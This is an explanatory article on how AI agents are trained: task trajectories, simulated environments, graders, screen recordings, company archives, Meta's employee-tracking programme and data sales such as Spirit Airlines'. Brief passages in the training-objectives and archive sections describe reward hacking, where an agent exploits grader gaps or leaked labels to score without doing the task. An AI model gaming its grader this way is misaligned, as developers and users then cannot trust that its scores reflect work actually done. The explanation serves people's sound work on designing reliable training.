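# Training data for AI agents: task logs, simulated environments and tool-use traces

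## What an agent learns from: trajectories, environments and graders

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions and reading their results. The actions may be database queries, shell commands, clicks on a web page or messages to a person. Training such a model requires records of someone doing a job step by step, or software in which the model can try the job itself. Both differ a good deal from the books and web pages used in a language model's initial training.

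A chatbot takes a prompt and writes a response. An agent does this in a loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly. Wolfe explains the mechanics in *Agentic RL*. The model only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a special marker, the tool's name, the arguments and a closing marker. The closing marker stops the writing, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when it reaches a step limit, a test passes, or the model outputs that the task is done.

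*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how training an agent differs from ordinary chatbot training. A chatbot's training episode has one step, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response and is scored. An agent's episode has many steps, and its actions can change things outside the conversation. The agent also sees only part of its environment. For example, a support agent sees only the results of its lookups in a shop's order database, not the whole database.

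Researchers were training agents in interactive programs before language-model agents existed. They used Atari games, through the Arcade Learning Environment, and simulated robots, through the MuJoCo physics engine. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put many such programs behind one interface. A reset command starts a new episode, and a step command takes an action and returns an observation, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, date the current wave of training language models this way to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since moved on to tasks with tools, websites and office software.

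### A refund, step by step

A shop's support agent might have three tools, which look up orders, read the shop's rules and issue refunds. A customer writes that order 4417 came late and asks for a refund. A good attempt might run like this.

| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4417 | Desk lamp, $64; promised 3 March, delivered 12 March; no refund so far |
| 2 | Read the rules on late delivery | More than seven days late: full refund on request. Otherwise: delivery fee only |
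| 3 | Refund $64 on order 4417 | Error: reason code missing |
| 4 | Refund $64 on order 4417, reason "late delivery" | Refund accepted |
| 5 | Look up order 4417 again | Refunded in full |
| 6 | Tell the customer that $64 is on its way | Conversation closed |

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. It includes the instruction, any reasoning the model writes, the actions it takes and the result of each. A tool-use trace is a trajectory of tool calls and results stored as a training example.

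A few symbols, close to those of Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, make the training methods easier to state. Write x for the instruction, here the customer's message together with the shop's standing orders to the agent. Write aₜ for the action at step t and oₜ for the observation that comes back. The trajectory is then

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ)

with n = 6 for the lamp. Everything up to the moment before action aₜ is the history, hₜ. The policy π (no relation to the shop's rules on refunds) is the model regarded as a way of choosing: π(a | hₜ) is the probability that it takes action a after history hₜ. Finally, R(x, τ) is the score of the whole attempt, for instance 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else.

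### Why ordinary text teaches little about acting

The shop's help page gives the refund rule, and the shop's accounts show a $64 refund to a customer in March. Neither records the sequence in steps 3 and 4, in which an action causes an error that is then corrected.

Most text shows the result of work but not the steps behind it, because people publish finished things. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, gives the example of pull requests, which programmers use to propose changes to a shared code base. The commit history shows which files a developer changed, but not how the developer found them, what they read first or which failing tests made them try again. Company documents and web pages also leave out the steps behind them. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a training recipe from NVIDIA, that pre-training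 collections, the raw text that models first learn from, usually contain almost no agent interactions.

Static text still helps a good deal. In one *daVinci-Dev* experiment, a 72-billion-parameter model trained only on real agent trajectories solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues from real repositories. The same model reached 54.8% when the training also included millions of Python pull requests, rearranged so that the issue and the relevant files come before the edits. The second mixture was about ten times larger, so volume may explain part of the gain. The rearranged pull requests also leave out the false starts of real work, because *daVinci-Dev* identified the relevant files by working backwards from the final change. A model can learn a lot about code from these examples, but little about how to recover after opening the wrong file.

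### Environment, task and grader

An environment is the software an agent acts in. It consists of a state, the available actions and the rules by which actions change the state. In the refund example, these are a small order database, the three tools and the code that rejects a refund without a reason code.

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a way to judge success. If the lamp had arrived on 8 March, the environment would be the same, but the task would be new and have a different right answer, because only the delivery fee is refunded when a delivery is five days late.

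The grader, also called a verifier, is the program, model or person that scores an attempt. A simple grader for the lamp refund would check that the database ends with one refund of $64 on order 4417 and no other change. Kang and colleagues use this kind of check in their simulated customer-service tasks, where a program compares the final database with a reference copy and checks that the agent gave the customer the correct result.

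One industry example of an environment from Barber and Denain is a code repository with a failing test suite, where the grader runs the tests after the agent's fix. Another is a clone of Airbnb, where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. A spreadsheet clone may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Barber and Denain also warn that people use the term "environment" inconsistently. In older usage, such as Gym's, it included the reward, and some people today use it for a single container with a single task.

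Wolfe explains that every attempt needs its own copy of the environment because actions change its state. If two attempts at the lamp task shared one database, the second could find the order already refunded, and repeating the six steps above would then be a mistake.

### Two training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the actions in example trajectories. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

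L(π) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the recorded action at each step. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

The sum includes actions but not observations. The order record in step 1 comes from the shop's database, so the agent never has to produce it. Trainers commonly "mask" such text, meaning that the model reads it but is not trained to predict it. Singhal and colleagues found that training on tool responses as well made the final agents worse.

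Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts by making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The quantity to push up is the expected score:

J(π) = E[R(x, τ)]

J is the average score the model would get across the tasks and the trajectories it produces if it attempted each task many times. If it attempts the lamp refund task eight times and gets the refund right in three, the estimate for that task is 3/8. The training algorithm then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely, though algorithms differ in how they compare attempts.

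No recorded action appears in J. An agent that reads the rules before looking up the order will score just as well as the one in the table, whereas the supervised loss penalises a preference for that sequence if every example uses the opposite one. But training now depends entirely on R. A grader that checks only the database also gives full marks to an agent that skips the rules and happens to guess the right amount. Wider gaps in what the grader checks allow reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing the work the task was meant to require.

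### One recorded path against an answer to any action

At step 3 of the lamp case, the agent could have mistyped a digit and refunded $640, refunded only the delivery fee, or refunded someone else's order. The log doesn't show the results of these actions because nobody took them. An environment can run any of them and return the result.

This difference matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a model trained on logs has a 0.95 probability of staying within the situations its logs cover at each step, independently of the other steps. It will stay within them for six steps about 74% of the time, and for fifty steps about 8% of the time. Once it reaches a situation the logs don't cover, further errors become more likely.

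Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested how much it helps to see the outcomes of actions the expert didn't take. At each step of the expert demonstrations, they had the model propose alternative actions, ran those actions in the environment and recorded the results, without scores. In one variant, the model first learned to predict these results and then trained on the demonstrations. In the other, it wrote explanations of why the expert's action had turned out better and trained on them along with the demonstrations.

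On Tau-Bench, a test of tool use in conversation with customers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on 35.9% of tasks after pure imitation and on 40.8% and 41.7% with the two variants. On WebShop, a simulated online store, imitation gave 47.3% and the variants 58.6% and 58.2%. In a control where the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing any alternative play out, its WebShop score fell to 25.0%. Extra explanation alone therefore does not account for the improvement, which seems to come from seeing the consequences of alternative actions. Most of the tests used small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains may not be the same size in the strongest current systems.

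This result is in some tension with the NVIDIA result on masking. Training a model to predict what the environment returns helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but hurt in Singhal and colleagues'. Differences in set-up could explain this. Zhang and colleagues used prediction as a separate warm-up, largely on the results of actions the model had itself proposed, while Singhal and colleagues were deciding whether to train on tool output inside ready-made traces. Neither paper includes an experiment that settles the question.

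*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the quality of the human demonstrator limits training on fixed trajectories, while the quality of the environment's reward limits interactive training. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it makes interactive training sound more available than it is. Many websites give no reliable signal of success; a form can appear to go through while half its fields are wrong. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen growing use of supervised fine-tuning for tool calling, which is more practical where good trajectories are easy to produce but a trustworthy grader is not.

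### Where agent data enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous and varied body of text. Mid-training continues on a large but more selective collection, such as code and long documents. Post-training then shapes behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes one post-training sequence: supervised fine-tuning with a greatly increased share of agent and coding data, then reinforcement learning for reasoning and agent tasks, then a general round of reinforcement learning. The stages share material; for example, the GLM-5 team built many execution environments to obtain trajectories for the supervised stage.

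Agent data used to be reserved for post-training but are increasingly used earlier. In the NVIDIA recipe, traces drawn from over a million trajectories make up 10% of the mid-training mixture. To measure their effect, Singhal and colleagues mid-trained one model with the traces and one without, then fine-tuned both, along with the original model, in the same way. The original solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified, the version mid-trained without traces solved 60.5%, and the version with them solved 63.5%. The researchers keep the share small because prolonged training on traces can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

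The benefit of early exposure depends on the training that follows. In *daVinci-Dev*, mid-training on pull requests raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 38.0% to 46.4% when a weak set of demonstrations followed, but only from 56.6% to 58.2% when a strong set did. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its released models, likewise finds that mid-training makes little difference under the company's usual test harness. Across a range of harnesses, Singhal and colleagues measured an average gain of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified for the larger model after short fine-tuning, so much of the benefit may come from coping better with unfamiliar set-ups.

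Some developers now introduce agent trajectories even earlier, during pre-training. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, describes a model trained on more than 100 billion tokens of verified agent trajectories in a late pre-training stage devoted to long documents. Those tokens made up around one per cent of the 11.8 trillion in the whole run.

The material for these stages comes from five sources, and the late lamp could turn up in any of them:

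- recordings of people using computers, such as a screen capture of a human clerk handling the complaint;
- company archives and workflow records, such as the shop's old tickets, emails and refund ledger;
- logs of agents already in use, if the shop has put one to work and kept its tool calls;
- tool-use traces that people write, or models generate, specifically for training;
- simulated environments, such as a copy of the shop with invented customers, which can return a result for actions that nobody has recorded.

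## Recordings of people using computers

The most direct of these five sources is a recording of a person using a computer. Suppose the shop's clerk refunds the late lamp by hand in a desktop program. A recorder can save what the screen showed, as video or screenshots, and what the clerk did, as mouse and keyboard events. It can also save the structure of the interface, using the HTML of a web page or the accessibility tree that many desktop programs provide. An accessibility tree lists the buttons, fields and labels on screen, and exists mainly for blind users' screen-reading software.

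A raw recording has to be processed before it becomes a trajectory. It contains far too many events and lacks the names of the buttons the user clicked, the user's goal and the user's reasoning. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a recorder that runs in the background on personal computers. They used it to collect a large set of demonstrations, named AgentNet, and published the data along with the processing steps.

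### From mouse events to training steps

A single task can produce thousands of events, most of them intermediate cursor positions. Wang and colleagues compress the events with fixed rules. Part of the clerk's refund might look like this after compression:

| What the recorder saves | Training action |
|---|---|
| 140 cursor positions, then mouse button down and up at (812, 440) | click(812, 440) |
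| Key 6 down and up, key 4 down and up | write("64") |
| Nine small turns of the mouse wheel | scroll(0, −9) |
| Ctrl down, S down, both up | hotkey(ctrl, s) |

Each action then needs the screen the clerk was looking at when deciding on it. Wang and colleagues start from the beginning of the mouse movement and search backwards for the last visibly different frame. They don't use the frame at the moment of the click because the cursor is already on the right button by then, and a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is.

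To name the element clicked at (812, 440), Wang and colleagues' software searches the accessibility tree or HTML for the box that most likely contains that point and takes its text, perhaps "Amount". If the box has too little text, a GPT model predicts what the element is. The names help people check a recording. The trained agents receive only screenshots and output coordinates, so the researchers also turned the boxes into 189,000 separate exercises in finding an element on the screen.

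The demonstrator records one task at a time and writes an instruction stating its goal. A language model later makes the instruction more precise. A recording of an ordinary working day is harder to use because nobody marks where one task ends and the next begins, and a clerk may leave a refund half done to answer a colleague.

A language model also supplies the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the screens before and after every action and label the action right, wrong or redundant. The model then wrote thoughts that might have led to each action, using a screenshot with a red mark where the click landed. Training skips the wrong steps, but the thoughts at a later step can mention the error and include a plan to fix it. The model reconstructed all of these thoughts with the person's next action as input, and they may have little to do with what the person was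 thinking.

### AgentNet's size, cost and effect

AgentNet has 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 from Windows and 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu. They average 18.6 steps and cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The more than 600 annotators were students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies. They picked tasks involving some 200 popular programs and sites or made up their own. Collection took six months and cost about $20,000. Adding machine-written reasoning brought the total to about $32,000, or roughly $1.40 a task. The annotators are not always experts, and Wang and colleagues note that they may miss the most efficient method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script.

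A small model trained on 27,000 trajectories of bare screenshots and actions completed just 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks on Ubuntu. With the full recipe, it completed 18.5%. The recipe's additions include the reasoning, a different way of presenting earlier steps and some general text, so the gain can't all be attributed to the reasoning. In a narrower comparison on 17,000 trajectories, Wang and colleagues replaced short thoughts with longer ones that check for errors, and the score rose from 11.5% to 15.3%.

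More demonstrations helped too, even from other operating systems. The model scored 9.8% when trained on 7,000 Ubuntu demonstrations, and 18.5% when trained on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS.

The largest OpenCUA model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. The model it started from scored 5.0%. Human recordings don't explain the whole gain, because the training data also included 8,000 trajectories that an AI agent produced. The OpenCUA results are from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% in the same comparison, so they are more useful for judging the data than what agents can do now.

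*CUA-Suite* (2026), a newer collection, keeps more of what the OpenCUA rules discard. It includes continuous video at 30 frames a second, with the path of the cursor, for about 10,000 tasks in 87 applications, and written reasoning that averages 497 words per step. The video totals 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task, so the collection records short tasks in detail but has little on work that takes hours.

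### Recovering actions from video

Far more screen recordings lack mouse and keyboard data than include it. YouTube has many software tutorials that show the cursor moving and text appearing but don't record the clicks and key presses.

For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) paid contractors to play the video game Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's action from the video frames around it. They used the model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, then trained an agent to imitate the labelled play.

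The method works because an action is easier to identify afterwards than to predict. An agent has to choose aₜ from what it has seen up to step t, while the inverse dynamics model estimates aₜ from the whole clip, including the frames after t. If the amount box is empty in one frame and contains "64" shortly afterwards, somebody typed 64. To predict this beforehand, a model would have to infer the clerk's goal. Baker and colleagues' labeller correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in gameplay it had not trained on, and it needed about a hundredth of the data that direct imitation did.

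The resulting agent could chop trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. It rarely did so, averaging 0.19 tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to desktop software. They trained their labeller on recordings made with the OpenCUA tool, kept stretches of video in which a cursor was visible, and extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. GPT-5 wrote the missing thoughts, partly from what the presenter said around the time of each action. Training on these steps before a smaller set of human demonstrations raised success on OSWorld-Verified to 15.8%, from 9.3% with the demonstrations alone. Part of that gain came from extra computation at test time. The model trained on the videos also had several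 times as much training, so the comparison doesn't show how video steps compare with an equal amount of other training data.

*Watch and Learn* (2025) likewise infers actions from consecutive screens. An agent can train on the resulting tutorials and can also receive a relevant one as a worked example during a task.

Some actions, such as copying text with Ctrl+C, usually change nothing on screen, so a labeller can at best guess that the text was copied from the paste that follows. Tutorials also tend to show fewer mistakes than ordinary computer use, since presenters can rehearse and edit out errors. An agent that learns from them may see very few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

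### How errors accumulate

If errors are independent, an agent that chooses correctly at 99% of steps gets through 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Some of the other 63% of runs may still succeed if a single error isn't enough to ruin the task.

The classic result on imitation drops the independence assumption. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved it in 2010. Let n be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, with 1 for a bad outcome. Let ε be the average probability that the learner departs from the expert's action, measured in situations that the expert's own runs reach. If C is the expected total cost of a run, then

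C(learner) ≤ C(expert) + n²ε

Until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, it is in situations the expert also reaches, so the chance that it departs at all is at most nε. After that, it may face situations that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, it incurs a loss of 1 on every remaining step, which adds at most n. Multiplying this loss by the chance of departing gives n²ε.

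For 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100. That is the largest cost a run can have, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.001, the added cost is at most 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

It is a worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. Office software usually makes recovery easier, with undo commands and back buttons. Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model chose an acceptable action in 79.1% of the steps of a test built from held-out recordings. At that rate, it would get 15 steps in a row right about 3% of the time, and seven in a row about 19%. On OSWorld-Verified, the model finished 29.7% of tasks within 15 steps, and its successful runs averaged about seven steps. The comparison is loose, because the two tests use different tasks and operating systems, but it suggests that many steps scored as wrong do no lasting harm.

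Other small differences do seem to affect whether a model solves a task, even when they should be irrelevant. Wang and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on the same tasks 16 times. They turned off random sampling, and the starting states differed in little more than details such as the system date. The model solved 20.1% of the tasks in a single run and 38.6% in at least one of the 16.

### What a log cannot show

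More recordings of the same kind of work reduce ε, but they don't show the effects of actions that nobody took. Suppose every clerk on record pressed the Refund button once and waited. A second press might do nothing in one version of the shop's software and refund the customer twice in another. Both versions would produce the same recordings, so an agent couldn't learn which one it is using from any number of them. To find out, someone has to press the button twice, preferably in a copy of the software.

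One remedy is to collect corrections in the situations the agent gets into. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The agent attempts the task, an expert marks the right action for each situation it reached, the agent trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a penalty of at most u, the total added penalty is roughly unε instead of n²ε. With u = 3, n = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 3 instead of 100. Here, though, ε is the error rate in the agent's own situations, which may be harder to keep low.

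This approach requires an expert in every round and an environment where the agent can safely make mistakes. Logs of agents already in use contain plenty of the agent's own mistakes, but usually not an expert's correction for each. In AgentNet, Wang and colleagues used an easier substitute, letting demonstrators make mistakes and training the model to notice and repair them. But these are human mistakes, and a model that misreads a screenshot may end up in situations no annotator would reach.

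Offline reinforcement learning tries to get more out of the log as it stands. It learns a value Q(h, a), the score an agent can expect after taking action a with history h. A common training target is

r + max Q(h′, a′)

where r is the reward recorded for the step, h′ is the history after it, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. This can combine the good parts of different attempts. If one clerk found the order quickly but botched the refund, and another was slow to find it but refunded it properly, the learned values can favour the quick search followed by the proper refund.

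Q is an estimate, and it can be far too high for actions nobody took, because the log contains no outcome to correct it. Taking the maximum over actions selects these overestimates. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that are rare in the log. This makes the agent safer to train and also keeps it close to what people already did. The agent still cannot learn what a second press of the Refund button does. Screen recordings also lack rewards unless someone judges how each task went.

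Even judging a new policy from old logs gets hard over many steps. The standard correction weights each logged attempt by how much more likely the new policy π was to produce it than the people who did, whose behaviour we can write as β:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / β(aₜ | hₜ)

If the policy being evaluated, π, is twice as likely as the person recorded to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, that attempt gets a weight of 1,024 and can dominate the estimate. If β, the probability that the person would take an action, is zero, the log contains no attempts with that action to weight. β also has to be guessed when the recordings are of people.

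Developers therefore tend to train an agent on recordings first and then let it practise. The Minecraft agent learned to make crafting tables by imitating web video, but it learned to make diamond tools only after reinforcement learning in the game. Making those tools takes a skilled player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Without the videos, reinforcement learning was unlikely to get started, because gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which a player pressing keys at random would almost never manage.

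### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

AgentNet's demonstrators knew they were performing for a recorder, whereas Meta tried to record its own employees doing their normal work. In April 2026 it began installing software under the name Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' computers. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in a set list of work applications and websites, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

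Meta said its models still struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and needed examples of how people really use computers. Logging keys makes sense for shortcuts, which video often fails to show. For dropdown menus, hired demonstrators would probably have done just as well, at AgentNet's price of a dollar or two a task. Recording ordinary work adds the variety of real jobs, with their interruptions and odd cases, but it also captures everything else that people type at work.

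Employees could not opt out at first. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, telling an employee who asked, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Gmail was on the approved list, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews. It excluded staff in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections there. In the same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

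Employees objected that the software could pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. The rule described above, which merges two key presses into "64", would also merge the key presses of a typed password. Some employees also feared that they were training their replacements. Heise's *After protests* reports that staff handed out flyers, and that some ignored the consent prompt or disabled the program in their device settings. More than 1,600 had signed a petition by the end of May, and the total later passed 1,800.

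On 2 June, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) relayed a report of Meta's first concessions. The company would strengthen privacy protections, let some staff request exemptions and let everyone pause the tracker for 30 minutes at a time. The petitioners still wanted the programme scrapped. Mark Zuckerberg defended it at a staff meeting, arguing that models improve by learning from skilled people at work. Meta also said that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

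Despite that assurance, a flaw made the data accessible to Meta's whole workforce. The company learned of the flaw on 18 June, and a first fix failed, according to Outlook Business, citing Reuters. Meta then paused the programme. The exposed material included transcripts, private conversations and performance-related data, and one employee described finding personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. Bosworth told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

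The OpenCUA recorder shows that a less risky design was available. It sends nothing until the demonstrator reviews the recording and chooses to upload it, and reviewers then reject any task that contains private information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who decline leave a gap in the data. For Meta, that gap might have been large, given how many employees signed the petition.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. The company had not said what it did with the recordings it already had, or whether it had trained any model on them.

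## Company archives and workflow records

Meta had to install software to watch its staff work, but most companies already hold years of records of what their staff did. Emails and chat threads contain requests, disagreements and approvals. Ticketing systems record each complaint or fault from opening to closing. Customer databases hold orders and earlier contacts, and written procedures describe how staff should handle them. These records come from real work, so they cover jobs that run for weeks, unlike AgentNet's short demonstrations. An agent may learn from them when to give a refund, but it can't learn where the Refund button is because they don't include clicks.

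Event logs are the tidiest part of an archive. Each line records a case, an activity, a time and the person or system responsible. Researchers in process mining, who use such logs to reconstruct how organisations work, often study a public log from 2012 that contains about 262,000 events from 13,087 loan applications at a Dutch bank. The log shows that an employee went back to an applicant twice, but not what the employee read before approving the loan.

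### One late lamp in five systems

Suppose a human clerk, Dana, handled order 4417, and the case was messier than the one the agent faced earlier. The carrier first tried to deliver the lamp on 8 March, five days late, but nobody was home. It delivered it on 12 March, nine days late. The shop's seven-day rule for full refunds doesn't specify which date counts.

| Time | System | Record |
|---|---|---|
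| 8 March, 14:10 | Carrier's log | Delivery attempt on order 4417; nobody home |
| 12 March, 11:32 | Carrier's log | Successful delivery of order 4417 |
| 13 March, 09:05 | Email | Customer asks for a refund on order 4417 |
| 13 March, 09:20 | Ticketing | New ticket from that email, assigned to Dana |
| 13 March, 09:41 | Chat | Dana asks Lee, a manager, whether "the lamp lady" gets a full refund |
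| 13 March, 09:44 | Chat | Lee asks Dana to phone |
| 13 March, 10:15 | Refund ledger | $64 refund on order 4417 by Dana |
| 13 March, 10:17 | Ticketing | Dana closes the ticket as "late delivery, refunded" |

The order number joins most of these records. The chat doesn't contain it, so a program has to match the messages by the people, the time and the word "lamp", and it could match the wrong ones if Dana had two lamp complaints that morning. Someone also has to decide what counts as a case. If each ticket is a case, a customer who writes twice about one lamp produces two cases, and neither makes sense alone. If each order is a case, one email about three orders belongs to three cases.

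The records contain several decisions. Dana first chose to ask a manager instead of deciding alone. One of them then decided to refund the full $64, but the reason is missing from the records because Dana and Lee settled it on the phone. Dana closed the ticket without claiming anything back from the carrier, which might have been a decision or an oversight.

### From archive to training task

The first job is de-identification, which means removing or altering details that link a record to a person. Software can replace "Dana" with "Employee 17" wherever a database column holds a name. It is less reliable with a phrase like "the lamp lady", which isn't a name but might let a colleague or neighbour recognise the customer.

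The replacements have to preserve the links between records. If Dana becomes Employee 17 in the chat and Employee 52 in the ledger, nobody can tell that the person who asked the question also issued the refund. Database engineers call intact links referential integrity. Moving every date in the case by the same number of days hides the real dates but keeps the nine-day delay. MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, shifts each patient's dates this way. In the lamp case, the dates on the shop's rules would have to move too, or the agent might consult a version that wasn't in force.

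Next, the developer picks a moment, such as 09:41 on 13 March, and rebuilds what Dana could have looked up then. If s₀ is an old saved copy of the company's systems and Δ₁, Δ₂, … are the later changes in order of time, the state at time t is

sₜ = s₀ with every change up to time t applied

This works only where the systems kept a history of changes, and many overwrite the old values. The order's entry may now read "refunded in full", with no sign that it was ever open, and someone may have rewritten the refund rules since.

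The developer then hides everything that happened after 09:41. Earlier records can also contain later information, so deleting the later records isn't enough. The ticket dates from 09:20, but its label, "late delivery, refunded", dates from 10:17. An email thread exported as a single file includes later replies. An agent that finds this information can score perfectly without making a decision.

Finally, the agent gets the customer's request and a way to search the rebuilt records, and has to choose what to do. The choice recorded in the archive can serve as the example in supervised fine-tuning or as the grader's reference answer in reinforcement learning. But the archive, like any log, doesn't show how a customer would have replied to an offer that nobody made. Developers can also use the records to fill a simulated workplace. micro1, a Californian training-data company, builds environments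 this way, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026).

### The clerk as answer key

Suppose the shop's clerks decide correctly in 85% of cases. An agent that is always right will agree with them 85% of the time, but one that has learned their habits, including their predictable mistakes, can agree with them more often. A grader that rewards agreement would then favour the worse agent.

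Experts often disagree more than their employers think. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. An ordinary archive doesn't show this disagreement, because it contains only one price per case, set by whichever underwriter was assigned it.

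Using the later outcome as the standard avoids some of this, but the outcome of the option not chosen is never recorded. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They estimated that following its predictions could reduce failures to appear by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because the courts assigned cases more or less at random. A shop that assigns its tickets at random could compare generous and stingy clerks in the same way. Most archives lack random assignment, and senior clerks probably get the hard cases.

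Lee's choice could also have been right for reasons that weren't recorded. Perhaps the customer was about to place a large order, or the carrier had a history of inventing delivery attempts. An agent that sees only the written rule and the outcome may learn to ignore the rule. It would be safer to show the rebuilt case to several experienced people who don't know what happened, and to treat Lee's choice as one more opinion.

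### What buyers pay

These problems haven't deterred buyers. In October 2026, micro1 committed $1 billion to buying and licensing company data over the following 12 months, with capital from Citi and Hercules Capital. Constantin reports three price levels: more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership, more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing work across several teams, and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. At the lowest price, $1 billion would pay for at most 10,000 companies. Sellers keep ownership of their data and can review samples before micro1 uses them.

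The company had already been buying data quickly before then. *Google's $10MN Spirit Deal Reveals AI Is Putting a Price on Enterprise* (Willing, 2026) reports that micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, claimed in August that more than 1,000 companies had signed up within weeks. In a September court filing, micro1 said it had made more than 50 data purchases in 45 days, but it did not name the sellers or disclose the prices.

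Closed startups are another source. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, sells their archives. Shao (2026) reports in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* that Turing, which supplies training data to AI developers, has bought between five and ten failed startups' code bases for an average of tens of thousands of dollars each. Shao found no reliable market average for a failed company's data. With few published sales, a seller can't easily tell whether an offer is fair.

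### The Spirit Airlines sale

The most closely documented sale is of internal records from Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the records in a bankruptcy auction on 14 August with a bid of $10 million. They included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams items, so Google bid less than two cents per item. It also agreed to pay for de-identifying the records.

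Airlines rely on procedures, but weather, breakdowns and absent crew often disrupt them. Ogunsemowo (2026), in *Google to pay $10M for Spirit Airlines’ de-identified data in bankruptcy sale*, identifies dispatch, maintenance, crew scheduling and disrupted flights as rich sources of process data. Spirit's August asset list, itemised in PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026), included 667,563 IT tickets, about 5 million crew pairings, 3 billion records of passengers moved to other flights and 516 code repositories. The repositories included review discussions and test results alongside the code changes, which make it much easier to work out why a programmer made a change.

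The list was less useful for a case like the lamp. It included 9.3 million refund records but left out nearly 16 million customer chats and 31 million call recordings, so a developer could often see that Spirit had refunded a customer but not what the customer had complained about.

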